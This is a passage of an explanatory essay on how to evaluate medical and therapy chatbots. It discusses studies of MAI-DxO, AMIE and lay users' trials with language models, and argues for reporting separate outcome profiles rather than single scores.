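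The patient is the biggest weakness of this setup as a test of conversation. In the earlier version, a language model called the Gatekeeper held the full case file and answered questions in clinical language. If the doctor or MAI-DxO ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about this before ordering any tests, the patient admitted it, and MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis for $795. The same underlying model without MAI-DxO's procedure reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431.

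The question was clever, but a real patient might have lied in response. People also forget when a pain started, or misunderstand what the doctor wants to know. MAI-DxO's score is good evidence that it can choose the right questions, but much weaker evidence that it could get accurate answers from a real patient.

Nori and colleagues also could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, because every patient in the hard cases was seriously ill. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves.

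Tests that use real cases still do not measure conversation if the patients have already been treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in Science, in which researchers graded an OpenAI model on past cases from a Boston emergency department. The model often outperformed doctors, but hospital staff had conducted the conversations with patients.

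### From the model's answer to the user's decision

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what happens when ordinary people talk to a language model themselves. They gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, which is the second comparator (usual resources).

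The researchers also tested each model alone, giving it the full scenario and the same questions. The table lists the relevant conditions, starting with the model's own answer and ending with the user's.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned it while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
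| User named it in their final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models' average score fell by 26 points, from 94.9% to 68.6%, when they had to rely on what users told them. Users' final answers scored at least another 34 points lower, so the larger loss came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

The transcripts help to explain both losses. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models could also be dangerously inconsistent. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding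 around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of people using a language model. There was no significant difference in choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. With 600 responses in each group and about 43% of them correct, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is:

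1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 600) = 0.056

That is nearly six percentage points either way, so a large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. Bean and colleagues write in their summary of the study that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". This is fair for naming conditions but too strong for deciding whether to call an ambulance, where the groups did about equally well.

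The trial is also limited because its participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues warn that better models may not produce better results for users, but tests of old models can't show whether that is true.

A comparison with AMIE suggests that getting the necessary information from patients is the easier part of the problem. AMIE leads the interview, as a doctor would, instead of leaving patients to decide what to mention, and it listed the right diagnosis for 90% of real patients. But Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list, not how patients interpreted it. Patients who had to act on that list without seeing a doctor might have had the same trouble as Bean and colleagues' participants.

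Developers cannot easily avoid trials with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the simulated users did better than the real ones and did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. Medical exam scores were not much use either, since people sometimes scored below 20% when using models that had scored above 80% on relevant exam questions.

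### When rapport is part of the result

To benefit from therapy or tutoring, people usually have to come back, be honest and do some work between sessions. Their relationship with the therapist or tutor helps them do this, and they also value it for itself.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from medicine, using a version of AMIE that can see and hear the patient. Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scenarios, performing each one with both AMIE and one of ten primary care doctors. Another 20 doctors rated AMIE at least as good as the primary care doctors at taking a history, making a diagnosis, planning treatment and conducting a physical examination over video. The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition, but the primary care doctors for building rapport and partnership.

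The doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face. This made the comparison fairer in one way, but it also took away something doctors use to put patients at ease, so their advantage in rapport may be larger in an ordinary video call. How much that advantage matters is unclear. The patients were actors with no treatment to follow, so nobody could check whether those who felt more rapport would have been more likely to take their tablets.

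A trial of a therapy chatbot could check this by following people for several months, preferably including some time after they stop using it. It would need to measure their symptoms as well as how they felt about the chatbot. Comparing them with people on a waiting list would show whether the chatbot had any effect, and comparing them with people who saw human therapists would show whether it could replace those therapists. For a tutor, the obvious measure is an exam that students take without the tutor's help.

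Human supervision complicates such trials. Brodeur and colleagues mention Therabot, a therapy chatbot whose operators monitor every response and contact patients if a response is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern. This is a sensible precaution, but if patients get better, the supervision may be part of the reason.

### Why satisfaction, time and benefit come apart

Students may give excellent ratings to a tutor that does their homework for them, even though they learn nothing. Time spent talking is also a poor measure of what a chatbot achieves. One person may stop using a therapy chatbot because they have recovered and another because it was useless, while a third may talk to it for hours every day because they are getting worse. In the AMIE clinic study, the supervising doctors noticed that older patients often needed longer conversations because they typed slowly or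 had long lists of medicines, so we can't infer from the length whether they enjoyed the conversation or got more out of it.

Patients were satisfied with AMIE in some ways but not others. Most of the clinic's patients would have been happy to talk to it again, but fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Trust was lower than in the studies with actors, which is not surprising, because actors describing somebody else's illness have no private information at risk.

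Ratings also depend on who gives them. Doctors who read the clinic conversations rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns higher than the patients did. Even the patients' ratings may have been too high. Patients filled in the questionnaire after the supervising doctor had talked to them and corrected any mistakes, so they may have been partly rating the doctor.

Satisfaction still matters, because a patient who dislikes a chatbot may leave before mentioning a key symptom. But a high rating cannot show that a diagnosis is correct, just as the preference for ChatGPT's replies in Ayers and colleagues' study could not show that those replies were accurate.

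### Slow outcomes, company and new settings

Outcomes can take a long time to appear, and people may not agree on them. Eight weeks after the appointments in Boston, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Urgent complaints often clear up by themselves, and in such cases the treating doctor's opinion was counted as correct. That doctor had usually received AMIE's list of diagnoses beforehand, so AMIE could have been marked correct for a diagnosis the doctor had taken from it.

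Bean and colleagues avoided disputes by having three doctors revise each scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do. This makes scoring easier, but it leaves out the cases where doctors disagree, which are also where patients most need good advice. Slow outcomes are better handled by also measuring the steps that lead to them. Testers can find out on the same day whether the patient mentioned the important symptom, whether the chatbot named the condition and whether the patient understood. If the final outcome is disappointing, these measurements also show where things went wrong.

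The objection is stronger for conversations that have no goal beyond company. In these, the person's enjoyment is the outcome, and the preference question is a good way to measure it. Asking again a month later is still useful, because people can enjoy every conversation and regret how much time they spent on them. But a company that claims its chatbot makes people less lonely should measure loneliness, because that is the outcome it claims.

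Results may also fail to carry over between settings. MAI-DxO led the doctors by 47 points on the hard cases but by 33 on the more typical ones, mainly because the doctors did better on those. AMIE's lead over doctors disappeared in the clinic. Testers can reduce this problem by sampling situations from real use. For a general assistant, they could draw requests at random from people who have agreed to share their conversations, then follow up on what those people did next.

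A real setting does not guarantee a representative sample. The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and the 100 patients who completed it were younger than its usual urgent patients. Participants also needed a computer, and the researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two people had to drop out during the chat because they really wanted to discuss one of these excluded problems, not the reason in their records. A scenario writer would probably not have thought of patients doing this.

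### A profile instead of one score

Since a chatbot can be good for one purpose and poor for another, testers should report each outcome separately. For AMIE at the clinic, such a profile might look like this:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of diagnoses | No significant difference from the doctors |
| Safety and appropriateness of plans | No significant difference from the doctors |
| Practicality and cost-effectiveness of plans | Doctors did better |
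| Help for doctors preparing for the appointment | Helpful in 75% of surveys from doctors who had read the material |
| Patients' willingness to use it again | Most were willing |
| Patients' trust in its honesty and confidentiality | Fewer than half were convinced |

An average of these rows would be meaningless because the importance of each row depends on the setting. AMIE's less practical plans might not matter to a clinic where doctors check every plan, but they would matter to a service without doctors. Each can weight the rows to suit its patients.

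However, developers can quote only the row that makes their chatbot look best. Testers can limit this by naming the main outcome before the study begins and by setting minimum standards where other strengths cannot make up for a failure. For example, a chatbot that tells someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room should fail, however kind its tone.

Rare mistakes need far more conversations than most of these studies had. The supervising doctors in Boston did not have to stop any of the 100 chats with AMIE. But even if AMIE had a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be:

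0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

A profile should give the number of conversations behind each row, because a chatbot with no safety failures in 100 conversations could still pose a risk that no hospital would accept for thousands of patients.
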